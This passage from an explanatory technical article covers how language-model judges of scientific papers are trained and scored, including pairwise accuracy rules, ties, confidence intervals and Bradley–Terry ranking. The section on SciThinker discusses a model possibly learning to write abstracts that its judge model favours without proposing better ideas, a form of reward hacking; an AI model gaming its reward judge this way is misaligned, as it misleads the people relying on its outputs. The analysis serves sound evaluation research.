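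The developers then drop every pair whose mean review scores are less than 1.5 points apart, and they use each paper only once. Labels for close pairs are often wrong, so training on them would partly teach the model to repeat reviewers' errors. But without them, the model isn't trained on most of the hard decisions near the acceptance line.

During fine-tuning, a much larger Qwen model writes about 200 words of reasoning on each pair, based on the titles and abstracts, and the smaller model learns to set out its comparisons in the same way. The larger model's reasons are guesses, though, and may differ from the reviewers' reasons for their scores.

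Reinforcement learning follows. The model makes eight attempts at each pair, each with its own reasoning and choice. An attempt earns a reward *R* of 5 if the choice matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The method then calculates how much better each attempt did than the group:

advantage = *R* − mean(*R*).

If six of the eight attempts are right, the mean reward is 3.75. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.25 and each wrong one has an advantage of −3.75. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, with a limit on how much one update can change their probabilities. If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair.

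The reward depends only on the choice, so a correct choice reached through bad reasoning receives the same reward as one reached through good reasoning.

#### SciJudge

Tong and colleagues train SciJudge by reinforcement learning alone, on a much larger set of pairs. They began with 2.1 million papers posted up to the end of 2024 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, often before publication. They paired papers from the same subfield and a similar date, and labelled the one with more citations as stronger. A pair had to meet two conditions:

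*c*ₕ − *c*ₗ ≥ 8 and (*c*ₕ − *c*ₗ)/*c*ₕ ≥ 0.3,

where *c*ₕ is the higher citation count and *c*ₗ the lower. A pair with 20 and 12 citations qualifies, because the gap is 8 citations and 40% of the higher count. A pair with 30 and 22 has the same gap but fails, because 8 is only 27% of 30.

This produced 720,341 pairs, of which 83% come from physics, 10% from computer science and 4% from mathematics. The training set therefore covers a much broader range of subjects than ICLR does.

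The model receives a prompt with the title, abstract and publication date of both papers and has to pick the one with more citations. The prompt doesn't mention quality. In one example from Tong and colleagues, SciJudge compared a paper on an algorithm for training language models with a paper on generating training data. It correctly picked the algorithm paper, partly on the grounds that optimisation algorithms would stay relevant for longer. That is a sensible reason to expect more citations, but it doesn't show whether either paper is sound.

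As with CNPE, the model makes eight attempts at each pair. A correct choice earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the advantage is

advantage = (*r* − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*),

where *r* is the reward and std is the standard deviation within the group. With six correct attempts out of eight, a correct attempt gets 0.58 and a wrong one gets −1.73. If only one attempt is correct, it gets 2.65, so training pushes hard towards right answers that the model seldom finds.

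CNPE leaves out the division by the standard deviation. This division would give relatively more influence to pairs on which nearly all attempts agree. SciJudge also penalizes its model for moving too far from the original model, which helps preserve the model's other abilities. CNPE drops this penalty so that its model can change more freely.

#### NAIPv2

Zhao and colleagues' NAIPv2 writes no reasoning. It adapts Llama 3, an open model from Meta, to read one paper's title and abstract and return a single number. During training, the same network scores both papers in a pair, and the difference between the scores gives the probability that paper A is stronger:

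P(A is stronger) = sigmoid(*y*ₐ − *y*ᵦ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*y*ₐ − *y*ᵦ)),

where *y*ₐ is A's score and *y*ᵦ is B's. The sigmoid function turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1, and equal scores give 0.5. The label *z* is 1 if A is stronger according to the reviews and 0 if B is. With *p* as the predicted probability, the loss for the pair is

loss = −[*z* × ln(*p*) + (1 − *z*) × ln(1 − *p*)].

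Suppose the network gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so *p* = 1/(1 + e^−0.8) = 0.69. If A is the stronger paper, the loss is −ln(0.69) = 0.37. If B is stronger, the loss is −ln(0.31) = 1.17, about three times as large.

Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss. If A is stronger, training pushes A's score up and B's down. Scores of 1.5 and 0.1, for example, would raise the probability to 0.80 and cut the loss to 0.22. If B is stronger, training pushes the scores the other way and more than twice as hard, because the size of the push equals the error in the predicted probability, which is 0.69 instead of 0.31.

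The loss uses only the order of the two papers. When Zhao and colleagues instead trained the model so that the difference between its scores matched the gap between the papers' review scores, the AUC fell from 0.782 to 0.699. When they combined the two goals, the AUC was 0.765. They attribute these drops to review scales that vary between fields and years.

They also start training mostly on pairs with wide gaps and add more close pairs later. This raised the AUC from 0.770 to 0.782, but the gain may not be real, because varying the minimum gap allowed in a pair moved the AUC up and down by larger amounts with no clear pattern. A minimum gap of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 gave the best result, a much looser limit than CNPE's 1.5 points.

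Training NAIPv2 takes far less computing power than training SciJudge. Zhao and colleagues trained NAIPv2 on about 10,000 pairs in roughly an hour with four graphics processors. Tong and colleagues trained SciJudge with more powerful processors and used 32 to 128 of them, depending on the size of the model.

### Reading papers together or separately

CNPE and SciJudge put both papers in one prompt, so the model can compare them directly. If both tackle the same problem, for example, it can detect that one tests its method under harder conditions. NAIPv2 processes one paper at a time. It was trained on comparisons, but in use it scores each paper separately and a program sorts the scores.

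This difference determines which errors are possible. A model that reads two papers together may change its answer when they swap places, which is called position bias. It can also contradict itself by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. NAIPv2 can't make either error. Swapping the papers in the worked example changes the difference from 0.8 to −0.8 and the probability from 0.69 to 0.31, so the verdict stays the same. Contradictory preferences are impossible because if A's number is larger than B's and B's is larger than C's, C's can't be larger than A's.

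A weakness of separate scores is that they may not be comparable across topics. NAIPv2 trains only on pairs from the same topic cluster and year. Adding a point to the score of every paper in one cluster would not change the loss, because the differences within that cluster would stay the same. The loss therefore does not put papers on computer vision and papers on learning theory on a common scale. Zhao and colleagues argue that the scale is consistent in practice because one network scores all the papers.

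Both designs can favour long papers, polished writing, popular topics or prestigious institutions if the text reveals these features and they help to predict the label. When the model scores each paper separately, such a preference adds the same amount to a paper's score whichever paper it is compared with. When the model reads both papers together, the effect can depend on the other paper. Both designs can also benefit from leakage.

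Separate scoring also takes less computation, since even an efficient sorting method would need about 10,000 comparisons to rank 1,000 papers. Zhao and colleagues tested a version of their model that read both papers together, and it had a lower AUC of 0.720. That result comes from one fairly small model, so it doesn't settle which design is better in general.

### Rewarding a model for its ideas

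Developers can use a comparator to train another model. Tong and colleagues did this with SciThinker, which reads the title and abstract of a published paper and proposes a follow-up study, also as a title and abstract. No reference label exists for a study that no one has carried out, so they used a small version of SciJudge to provide the reward.

For each published paper, SciThinker writes eight proposals, and SciJudge compares every proposal with the other seven, making 28 comparisons. The reward for a proposal is its share of wins:

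reward = wins / 7.

A proposal that wins five of its seven comparisons gets a reward of 0.71. SciThinker then learns the same way as SciJudge, by becoming more likely to produce proposals with above-average rewards. Each comparison has one winner, so the average reward is always 0.5, and the best of eight poor proposals gets the same reward as the best of eight excellent ones. SciThinker can therefore learn from the rewards which of its ideas SciJudge prefers, but not whether any of them is worth pursuing.

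The comparison prompt has SciJudge choose which proposal would have more citations if both appeared at the same time. SciThinker is therefore learning to write abstracts that SciJudge predicts will be cited more. Tong and colleagues tell SciThinker to keep abstracts to a moderate length, which makes it harder to influence SciJudge simply by changing their length.

Three other language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, tested the result by voting on which of two proposals had more potential. The larger version of SciThinker beat the model it started from on 81.5% of 200 papers from the months covered by its training data and on 83.0% of 200 later papers.

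Much of this gain did not depend on SciJudge's citation training. When Tong and colleagues replaced SciJudge with the same model before that training, the resulting proposals still won 73.0% and 70.5% of the time. Two equally good models would each be expected to win 50% of the time. Relative to that baseline, the judge without citation training produced about 60% to 75% of the improvement.

One explanation is that language models tend to prefer similar abstracts. SciThinker could then learn to write abstracts that one model prefers, and so win votes from the others, without proposing better ideas. The panel picked the more cited paper in 84.4% of SciJudge's test pairs, but this result doesn't rule that out, because those were published papers whose authors had not learned to write for a language model's preferences. Fan and colleagues also cite earlier research in which language models'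 overall judgements of ideas did not always predict the quality of the finished research. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that no one has tested SciThinker's proposals in experiments, and suggest carrying some out.

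## How pairwise accuracy is calculated

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that a judge puts in the same order as the reference label:

accuracy = pairs in the right order / pairs tested.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which a judge picks the stronger paper, so a judge that is right on 7 of 10 pairs has an accuracy of 70%. This formula doesn't specify which pairs to test, or how to count a pair when the judge gives both papers the same score or changes its answer when the papers swap places. Studies that report pairwise accuracy make these choices differently.

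### Three accuracies from one set of answers

Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs, each in both orders, and so gives 200 answers. It is right both times on 60 pairs and wrong both times on 15. On the other 25 it changes its answer, so one of its two answers is right.

Swap-consistent accuracy counts a pair as correct only if both answers are right, so it is 60%. Order-averaged accuracy counts each answer separately, which gives (120 + 25)/200, or 72.5%. Some evaluators instead drop the 25 pairs on which the judge changed its answer, which gives 60/75, or 80%.

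Each rule has its own chance level:

| Rule | Judge in the example | Coin toss for every answer | Always picks the first paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap-consistent | 60% | 25% | 0% |
| Order-averaged | 72.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Changed answers dropped | 80% | 50% | undefined |

Under the swap-consistent rule, a judge must pick the right paper in both orders, so a judge that guesses at random is expected to score 25%. A judge that always picks the first paper changes its answer whenever the order is swapped, so dropping pairs with changed answers leaves none to score.

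The expected score of a judge whose choices are unrelated to paper quality depends on how often it picks the same paper in both orders, so it is not always 25%. For example, a judge that always picks the paper with the longer title is consistent on every pair, and if title length is unrelated to quality, it scores about 50%. In general, if such a judge is consistent on a share *c* of pairs, its expected swap-consistent accuracy is *c*/2. The judge in the earlier example was consistent on 75% of pairs, so its 60% should be compared with 37.5%.

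A simple equation connects the first two rules:

order-averaged accuracy = swap-consistent accuracy + (share of changed answers)/2.

Without the share of changed answers, either figure gives only a range for the other. A swap-consistent accuracy of 60% is compatible with an order-averaged accuracy from 60% to 80%, and an order-averaged accuracy of 72.5% is compatible with a swap-consistent accuracy from 45% to 72.5%. A score under the third rule can be even less informative, because a judge that is consistent on only 10 of 100 pairs, and right on 8 of those, also scores 80%.

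Showing each pair only once takes half as many model calls. If the order is random, the expected result equals the order-averaged accuracy. If the stronger paper always comes first, a judge that always picks the first paper scores 100%. Tong and colleagues prevent this in their main test by putting the more cited paper first in exactly 500 of 1,000 pairs. They also show every pair in both orders and use the swap-consistent rule. Their panel of three language models voted for the more cited paper in 84.4% of test pairs, but each model was shown each pair only once, in random order. Because this procedure is looser, the panel's figure is not comparable with SciJudge's scores.

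### How a model can score 5.3%

The swap-consistent rule produces some strange-looking results. Tong and colleagues tested several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 before giving them any training on citations. Size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. The last column follows from the equation above:

| Parameters | Swap-consistent accuracy | Possible order-averaged accuracy |
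|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 5.3% | 5.3% to 52.7% |
| 3 billion | 28.0% | 28.0% to 64.0% |
| 7 billion | 50.2% | 50.2% to 75.1% |
| 32 billion | 63.5% | 63.5% to 81.8% |

The smallest model was right in both orders on 53 of 1,000 pairs. Random guessing in each order would have been right on about 250. The model probably picked the same position most of the time, whichever paper was there, so its low score doesn't mean that it preferred the less cited paper. Replies without a usable answer may also have lowered the score, since the model had to write out its reasoning and then give a single letter in a set format.

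The 7-billion-parameter model's score of 50.2% is about twice the 25% expected from coin tosses, although it is easy to mistake for chance. The model may have had some ability to predict citations, or it may have had a stable preference unrelated to them, like the judge that favours long titles. We can't tell which from the score alone.

Gains from training are also hard to interpret under this rule. Training raised the smallest model's accuracy from 5.3% to 61.9%, a gain of 56.6 percentage points. Its order-averaged accuracy after training must have been between 61.9% and 81%. If that figure was about 50% before training, it rose by between 12 and 31 points. The remaining 26 to 45 points came from the model changing its answer less often when the order of the papers was swapped, which is valuable in a judge but is not the same as recognising the stronger paper.

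### Pairwise accuracy without comparisons

Pairwise accuracy can be calculated even for a judge that never compares two papers directly. Rasool and colleagues have ReviewGuard rate each paper by itself from 1 to 10. A program then forms every pair and checks whether the higher-rated paper also has more citations.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, calculate pairwise accuracy for systems that read one paper at a time and list its problems as comments, without giving a rating. They assume that weaker papers attract more comments, so they count a pair as correct if the weaker paper received more. One of the systems is OpenAIReview, an open-source program that can run on different language models. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it made an average of 15.8 comments on the stronger papers and 22.2 on the weaker ones, and its pairwise accuracy was 83%.

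That figure measures how well the number of comments tracks quality. If GPT-5.5 read both papers and had to pick the better one, its accuracy might be higher or lower than 83%.

As with NAIPv2, swapping the order of two papers can't change these judges' answers. But the judges can give both papers the same rating or number of comments.

### Ties

Whole-number ratings produce many ties. If 1,000 papers are spread evenly over ten ratings, about 10% of pairs are tied. If nearly all the papers get a 5, 6 or 7, about a third of pairs are tied.

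The effect of a tie rule is clearest for a useless judge that gives every paper the same score. Under the formula that Zhao and colleagues give for NAIPv2, a pair is right if

(*ŷ*ᵢ − *ŷ*ⱼ) × (*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ) > 0,

where *ŷ* is the prediction for each paper and *y* is its label. Pairs with tied labels are left out. If two predictions are equal, the product is zero and the pair counts as wrong, so the useless judge scores 0%. Nguyen and colleagues count a tie as half right, which gives the same judge 50%.

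ReviewGuard's formula has no rule for ties. It takes each pair in the order in which the papers appear in the data and counts the pair as right if

(*r*ᵢ > *r*ⱼ) = (*c*ᵢ > *c*ⱼ),

where *r* is a paper's rating and *c* its citation count. The two statements must be both true or both false. When all ratings are equal, the statement on the left is always false, so the pair is right whenever the first paper listed does not have more citations than the second. If the list runs from most to least cited and no two counts are equal, the useless judge scores 0%. If the list runs the other way, it scores 100%.

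| Formula | Score of a judge that rates all papers equally |
|---|---|
| NAIPv2 | 0% |
| *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* | 50% |
| ReviewGuard | 0% to 100%, depending on how the papers are listed |

Ties from a more useful judge can be counted in the same ways as changed answers. A judge that orders 60 pairs correctly, gets 15 wrong and ties 25 has an accuracy of 60% if ties count as wrong, 72.5% if they count as half right and 80% if they are dropped.

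Differences of this size occur in published results. In *ReviewRL*, Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write reviews with ratings and scored the order of those ratings in two ways. The model scored 57.9% on a measure that counts a tie as right only if the labels are tied too, and 80.6% on the concordance index. They don't define their version of this index, but a common version leaves out ties. If theirs does, and few labels were tied, the model ordered about 58% of pairs correctly, got 14% wrong and tied 28%. Counting ties as half right would then give 72%.

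### AUC

AUC is also a pairwise accuracy. It is calculated over every pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, and ties usually count as half right. It doesn't measure how well the judge orders two accepted papers or two rejected ones.

Suppose a model gives two accepted papers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three rejected papers 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six pairs with one accepted and one rejected paper. The paper scored 0.9 ranks above all three rejected papers and the one scored 0.4 ranks above two of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 83%.

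A program could first turn the scores into predicted decisions by accepting every paper above 0.5. It would accept the papers with 0.9 and 0.7 and reject the others. Two of the six pairs would still be in the right order, one would be in the wrong order and three would be tied. Accuracy would fall to 33% if ties count as wrong and to 58% if they count as half right, even though the model's scores haven't changed.

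This matters for NAIPv2 because Zhao and colleagues say they calculate pairwise accuracy from predictions converted in this way. Their AUC formula also differs slightly from the usual one because it gives no credit for ties. That makes little difference for a model whose scores have many decimal places, but a judge that rated all papers equally would have an AUC of 0 instead of 0.5.

### Kendall's tau and Spearman's correlation

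Many studies report a rank correlation instead of an accuracy. Kendall's tau compares two rankings by counting pairs:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, every pair is either right or wrong, so

accuracy = (τ + 1)/2.

Ten papers, for example, form 45 pairs. If a judge's ranking puts 36 of them in the right order and 9 in the wrong order, τ is (36 − 9)/45 = 0.6 and the accuracy is 36/45 = 80%. These are the same result on different scales, although a τ of 0.6 can sound less impressive than an accuracy of 80%.

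The equation also holds with ties if each tie counts as half right in the accuracy and as zero in the numerator of τ. With 60 pairs right, 15 wrong and 25 tied, τ is 0.45 and the accuracy is 72.5%. The equation doesn't hold for versions of τ that adjust the denominator for ties.

Spearman's correlation uses how far each paper moves between the two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a paper's two ranks and *n* is the number of papers. Squaring makes one large move count for more than several small ones, so the same accuracy can go with different values of ρ.

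Suppose the true order of six papers is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. One judge ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, and another ranks them 2, 3, 4, 1, 5, 6. Both get 3 of the 15 pairs wrong, so both have an accuracy of 80%. The first judge moves every paper by one place, so Σ*d*² is 6 and ρ is 0.83. The second drops the best paper to fourth place, so Σ*d*² is 12 and ρ is 0.66.

For a large pool, ρ gives an approximate pairwise accuracy if the judge's scores and the labels are related as two jointly normal variables would be. The equivalent ordinary correlation is *r* = 2 × sin(πρ/6), and the earlier formula for two committees then gives the accuracy as 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

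| Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.13 | 57% |
| 0.43 | 0.30 | 65% |
| 0.61 | 0.43 | 72% |
| 0.78 | 0.58 | 79% |

The last two rows are for ReviewGuard. Rasool and colleagues report a correlation of 0.776 between its ratings and citations for the 1,000 most cited papers in their sample of rejected work, and 0.612 for all 2,365. They attribute the drop to noise among papers with few citations. Converted to pairwise accuracy, the two correlations differ by about 7 percentage points.

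The second row is NAIPv2, and it is unclear how Zhao and colleagues calculated its pairwise accuracy. Two of their tables list the same AUC (0.782) and ρ (0.432) for the final model, but one gives its pairwise accuracy as 0.649 and the other as 0.609. The 0.609 may be a copying error, because it is also the model's F1 score, which measures how well it predicts acceptance. The 0.649 is almost exactly what the conversion gives for a ρ of 0.432, which suggests that they calculated it from the model's original scores and the review labels. Predicted decisions could hardly have produced 0.649 against those labels, because a model that only accepts or rejects ties at least about half of all pairs. The match could still be a coincidence, because another version of the model has a listed pairwise accuracy of 0.620 and a ρ of 0.007, for which the conversion gives 50%.

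### The quality gap

The conversion gives NAIPv2 a pairwise accuracy of about 65%, but its AUC is 78%. Part of the difference is probably because AUC only compares accepted papers with rejected ones, and their review scores are usually quite different. A random pair may consist of two rejected papers with scores of 4.5 and 4.6.

An invented example shows how strongly the choice of pairs can affect a result. Suppose judge X is always 5 percentage points more accurate than judge Y at the same quality gap:

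| Gap in mean review score | Share of all pairs | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 point | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| 1 to 3 points | 40% | 70% | 65% |
| More than 3 points | 10% | 90% | 85% |
| **All pairs** | 100% | 64.5% | 59.5% |

If one study tests X on all pairs and another tests Y only on pairs more than 3 points apart, X scores 64.5% and Y scores 85%. Y then appears to be about 20 percentage points more accurate, even though it is the worse judge.

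Nguyen and colleagues show how much a real result can vary. They tested OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 on four sets of ICLR and NeurIPS papers:

| Stronger papers | Weaker papers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Orals, spotlights and award winners, chosen at random | Rejected papers, chosen at random | 66% |
| Award-level papers with the most citations and highest scores | Rejected, never published, lowest scores | 84% |
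| Most citations per year | Rejected and never published, chosen at random | 87% |
| Highest mean review scores | Lowest mean review scores | 94% |

The four sets differ in their labels as well as their gaps, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the gap. But the lowest accuracy comes from the only set in which neither group was chosen for extreme scores or citations. The overall accuracy of 83% combines the four sets in equal parts, and no conference receives such a mixture of papers.

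The way papers are selected can also widen the gaps between their ratings. Zeng and colleagues chose 472 ICLR papers so that their mean ratings were spread roughly evenly over the scale, which tests the model on very good and very bad papers as well as average ones. With an even spread from 1 to 10, two random papers are 3 points apart on average. If ratings instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the average gap would be about 1.4.

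Tong and colleagues require a wider citation gap between papers for testing than for training. The papers in a main test pair must differ by at least 32 citations and by at least 50% of the higher count, compared with 8 citations and 30% for training pairs. The test accuracy therefore doesn't show how well SciJudge does on closer pairs.

Ideally, a study would plot accuracy against the gap. Wijaya, Lo and colleagues (2026) do this for candidate drug molecules in *Scientific Discovery Under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings*. They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 which of two molecules had the higher value of a property, such as solubility, and checked its answers against laboratory measurements. To combine three datasets, they divided each difference in value by the property's standard deviation. Claude's accuracy was close to chance on pairs with the smallest gaps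 and reached about 65% to 66% on pairs with the widest.

These percentages don't measure accuracy on papers, and they may not even apply to random pairs of molecules, because the method asked Claude mainly about pairs whose order a cheaper judge had left uncertain. Still, accuracy was lowest on close pairs of molecules. With papers, the noise ceiling partly explains low accuracy on close pairs. Laboratory measurements have errors too, but they don't depend on reviewers' opinions, so the molecule results suggest that close pairs are also hard for other reasons.

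Pairwise accuracy also treats all mistakes alike. Reversing two papers with scores of 6.0 and 6.1 lowers accuracy as much as reversing two with scores of 3 and 8, though the first mistake does far less harm to a ranking. Wijaya and colleagues simulated judges with different patterns of error and found that their method for choosing molecules worked best when the judges erred mainly on close pairs.

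### Why the number of papers matters

Accuracy measured on a sample of pairs needs a confidence interval, a range that shows how much the result might vary with a different sample. The usual formula for a 95% interval is

accuracy ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the accuracy and *n* the number of pairs. It assumes that the pairs are independent, meaning that the result on one says nothing about the result on another.

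Pairs that share a paper are not independent. Suppose a test compares each of 10 strong papers with each of 10 weak ones, which makes 100 pairs. If one weak paper is so well written that the judge rates it above all the strong ones, 10 pairs are wrong because of that one paper. With a different weak paper in the sample, all 10 might have been right.

In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, 74 papers formed 400 pairs, and OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 83%. The usual formula would give a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 87%. Nguyen and colleagues instead used a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the original one. In each repetition, the program draws papers at random from the strong group and the weak group, putting each paper back after drawing it, until the new groups are as large as the originals. Some papers appear two or three times and others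 not at all. The program then forms all the pairs again and recalculates the accuracy. After 5,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results ran from 73% to 91%.

This interval is more than twice as wide as the one from the usual formula, and about as wide as the formula would give for 67 independent pairs. The 400 pairs therefore contain little more information than the number of papers would suggest. The uncertainty is larger still for single sets. For example, the 66% accuracy for orals, spotlights and award winners has an interval from 40% to 89%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

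When the program draws papers, leaving out a misjudged paper removes all of its pairs together. Drawing pairs instead would not solve the problem, because if the paper appears in 10 pairs, a random draw will nearly always include several of them. The program would then rarely calculate the accuracy without that paper.

The bootstrap understates uncertainty when a system gets a perfect score on a small sample. One simpler system ordered every pair correctly in the set chosen by review score, and its interval runs from 100% to 100%. Every new sample came from papers that the system had ordered perfectly, so no sample could contain an error, though the system could still make errors on other papers.

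Another solution is to use each paper only once. Tong and colleagues do this in a test on papers from 2025, where 904 pairs contain 1,808 different papers. The usual formula for the margin of error is then reasonable, and would give about 2.6 percentage points for an accuracy of 80%. But the test needs far more papers for the same number of pairs.

Showing a pair in both orders doesn't create a second independent pair either. In the example with 100 pairs, suppose each paper appears in only one pair. Treating the 200 answers as independent gives a margin of 6.2 points around the order-averaged accuracy of 72.5%. Grouping the two answers to each pair gives a margin of 7.3 points. The swap-consistent accuracy of 60% has a margin of 9.6 points.

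### What a study needs to report

The most useful numbers for a judge that reads two papers together are the counts of pairs it got right twice, got wrong twice and changed its answer on. All three accuracies can be calculated from these counts, so readers can compare the result with studies that used a different rule. The equivalent counts for a judge that scores papers one at a time are the numbers of right, wrong and tied pairs. Unusable replies need a separate count, because treating them as wrong can make a model look biased when it has only failed to follow the format.

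The counts mean little without the reference label and a description of how the pairs were chosen. The description should include any minimum gap, the typical gap, and the number of different papers as well as the number of pairs. For the judge in the example, a sufficient report might read:

We drew 200 papers at random from one year of ICLR and paired them at random, using each paper once. We kept pairs with close scores. The label was based on mean review score, and the median gap within a pair was 1.1 points. We gave the judge all 100 pairs in both orders, and all its replies were usable. It was correct in both orders on 60 pairs, wrong in both on 15, and changed its answer on 25.

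Reporting accuracy by the size of the quality gap between papers would make the result even more useful. Someone sorting papers near the acceptance line could use the accuracy on pairs of similar quality, and someone who only wants to filter out very weak submissions could use the accuracy on pairs with a large gap.

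## From single comparisons to a ranking

A comparison orders two papers, but a conference needs to rank its whole pool. Ranking papers by the share of comparisons they won works well if every paper is compared with every other. In a large pool, each paper is compared with only a few others, and one that happened to be compared with weak papers would rank too high. The Bradley–Terry model accounts for the strength of the papers each one was compared with.

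### The Bradley–Terry model

The model gives every paper a strength score θ and assumes that paper *i* beats paper *j* with probability

P(*i* beats *j*) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

Two papers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison. A paper that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. NAIPv2 uses the same formula but calculates each score from the paper's text. Here the scores are unknown, and the only evidence is which paper won each comparison.

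The usual way to find the scores is maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed results most probable. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of all the results together is the product of their separate probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum over all comparisons:

log-likelihood = Σ ln P(winner beats loser).

At the maximum, each paper's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

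Suppose ten judges compare papers A and B, and six choose A. Ten judges also compare B and C, and eight choose B. Nobody compares A and C. A has won 6 of its 10 comparisons and B has won 12 of its 20, so both have a win rate of 60%. The model puts A ahead of B by ln(6/4), or 0.41, and B ahead of C by ln(8/2), or 1.39. A ranks first because all of its comparisons were against B, while half of B's were against the weaker paper C. The model also puts A ahead of C by 1.79, which means it predicts that A would win 86% of comparisons between the two.

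Now suppose ten judges do compare A and C, and only seven choose A. No set of scores reproduces all three results exactly, so the fit has to compromise. It is easiest to work with *s* = e^θ, which starts at 1 for every paper. Each step then applies the rule

new *s* = wins / Σ [comparisons with an opponent / (own *s* + opponent's *s*)].

A has 13 wins, so its first new value is 13/(10/2 + 10/2) = 1.30. Repeating the rule for all three papers gives:

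| | A (13 wins) | B (12 wins) | C (5 wins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After one step | 1.30 | 1.20 | 0.50 |
| After two steps | 1.36 | 1.21 | 0.44 |
| Final | 1.39 | 1.20 | 0.43 |

Taking logarithms and shifting them so that they add up to zero gives scores of 0.44, 0.29 and −0.73. The fitted probabilities are close to the results but do not match them:

| | Observed | Fitted |
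|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 54% |
| B beats C | 80% | 74% |
| A beats C | 70% | 76% |

Paper A is expected to win 5.4 comparisons against B and 7.6 against C, which add up to the 13 it actually won. The 30 results are about 14 times as probable under these scores as they would be if all three papers had equal scores.

### What the results leave undetermined

Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change them. Making the scores add up to zero is a convention. A pool of excellent papers and a pool of poor ones can therefore have identical scores, so a conference can't use the model to decide how many papers deserve acceptance. The CNPE developers instead accepted a fixed 31.4% of papers, the average acceptance rate of the two previous years.

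The comparisons also have to connect all the papers. If judges compare vision papers only with each other and theory papers only with each other, adding 5 to every vision paper's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The scores then give a meaningful order only within each field. *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* checks that the papers are connected when it selects pairs of similar papers. If some papers have no link to the rest, the method widens its search for similar papers and tries again.

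A paper that wins every comparison has an infinite best-fitting score, even if it is linked to the other papers, because raising its score always makes its record more probable. This is common when comparisons are few. A paper with a 90% chance of winning each comparison has a 59% chance of winning all of its first five, but a 1.5% chance of winning all of its first 40.

The usual remedy is to limit how large a score can be. However, Wang, Shah and Ravi (2019) showed in *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons* that a limit set exactly at the true range makes the best items look worse than they are and the worst look better. The best item's estimated score can't be above its true score but can be below it, so the estimate is too low on average. They proved that a slightly wider limit greatly reduces this bias without a meaningful loss of accuracy.

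The CNPE developers tried eight methods of combining the same comparisons, including Bradley–Terry and PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. Pairwise accuracy was between 64.4% and 64.6% for seven of them and 62.8% for the other. The methods differed much more in how well their top 20 places identified good papers, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Plain Bradley–Terry scored 0.71 and the rest scored between 0.39 and 0.63. A few papers can change that score a lot because it covers only 20 places, but the choice of method would still matter more to a prize committee than to someone who wanted a rough order.

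### Why weak judgements add up, and when they don't

Suppose a judge prefers paper A to a random opponent 60% of the time and paper B to a random opponent 50% of the time. In a direct comparison it would pick A about 60% of the time. If each paper instead meets many random opponents, chance favours one paper in some comparisons and the other in others, and the win rates settle towards 60% and 50%. The middle column below shows how often A ends up with the higher win rate:

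| Comparisons per paper | Random errors only | B also gains from a bias |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 44% |
| 40 | 82% | 32% |
| 400 | 99.8% | 7% |

In the last column, B is a long paper and the judge favours length, which lifts B's win rate to 65%. Because this bias helps B in every comparison, it doesn't average out, and adding more comparisons makes the wrong order more certain.

Repeating a comparison with the same model and prompt may add little, because the model will often give the same answer for the same reason. Comparing the paper with different papers helps more, but those comparisons can still share errors. If an exaggerated claim in a paper's abstract leads the model to favor it in one comparison, the claim may have the same effect in the paper's next 39.

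Some biases can become random errors if the comparisons are set up well. If a judge favours whichever paper comes first, and each paper comes first about half the time, the bias helps each paper about as often as it harms it. But if the program always puts the paper with the smaller identification number first, papers with small numbers rank too high. The CNPE developers found this pattern in their model before training, and training removed it. *Who can we trust?* (2026) corrects the judge's probabilities for position before fitting the ranking model. A Bradley–Terry model can also include a term for order.

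### Choosing the pairs

Random pairing is the simplest design. In each round, a program pairs off all the papers at random, so 40 rounds give every paper 40 comparisons. Random pairing also makes it likely that a chain of comparisons links any two papers in the pool.

Pairing papers on similar topics made almost no difference to CNPE's final ranking, though it should make each choice easier to interpret because the judge doesn't have to weigh a theorem against a dataset. Pairwise accuracy was 64.2% with similar pairs only, 64.5% with random pairs only and 64.5% with both. The mixture mattered more during training, where leaving out either kind of pair lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

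A Swiss tournament, a format common in chess, pairs papers at random in the first round and by similar win-loss records after that. The number of rounds is usually the base-2 logarithm of the number of papers, rounded up. This format avoids comparisons whose results are easy to predict, but it concentrates comparisons on close pairs, where judges are least accurate.

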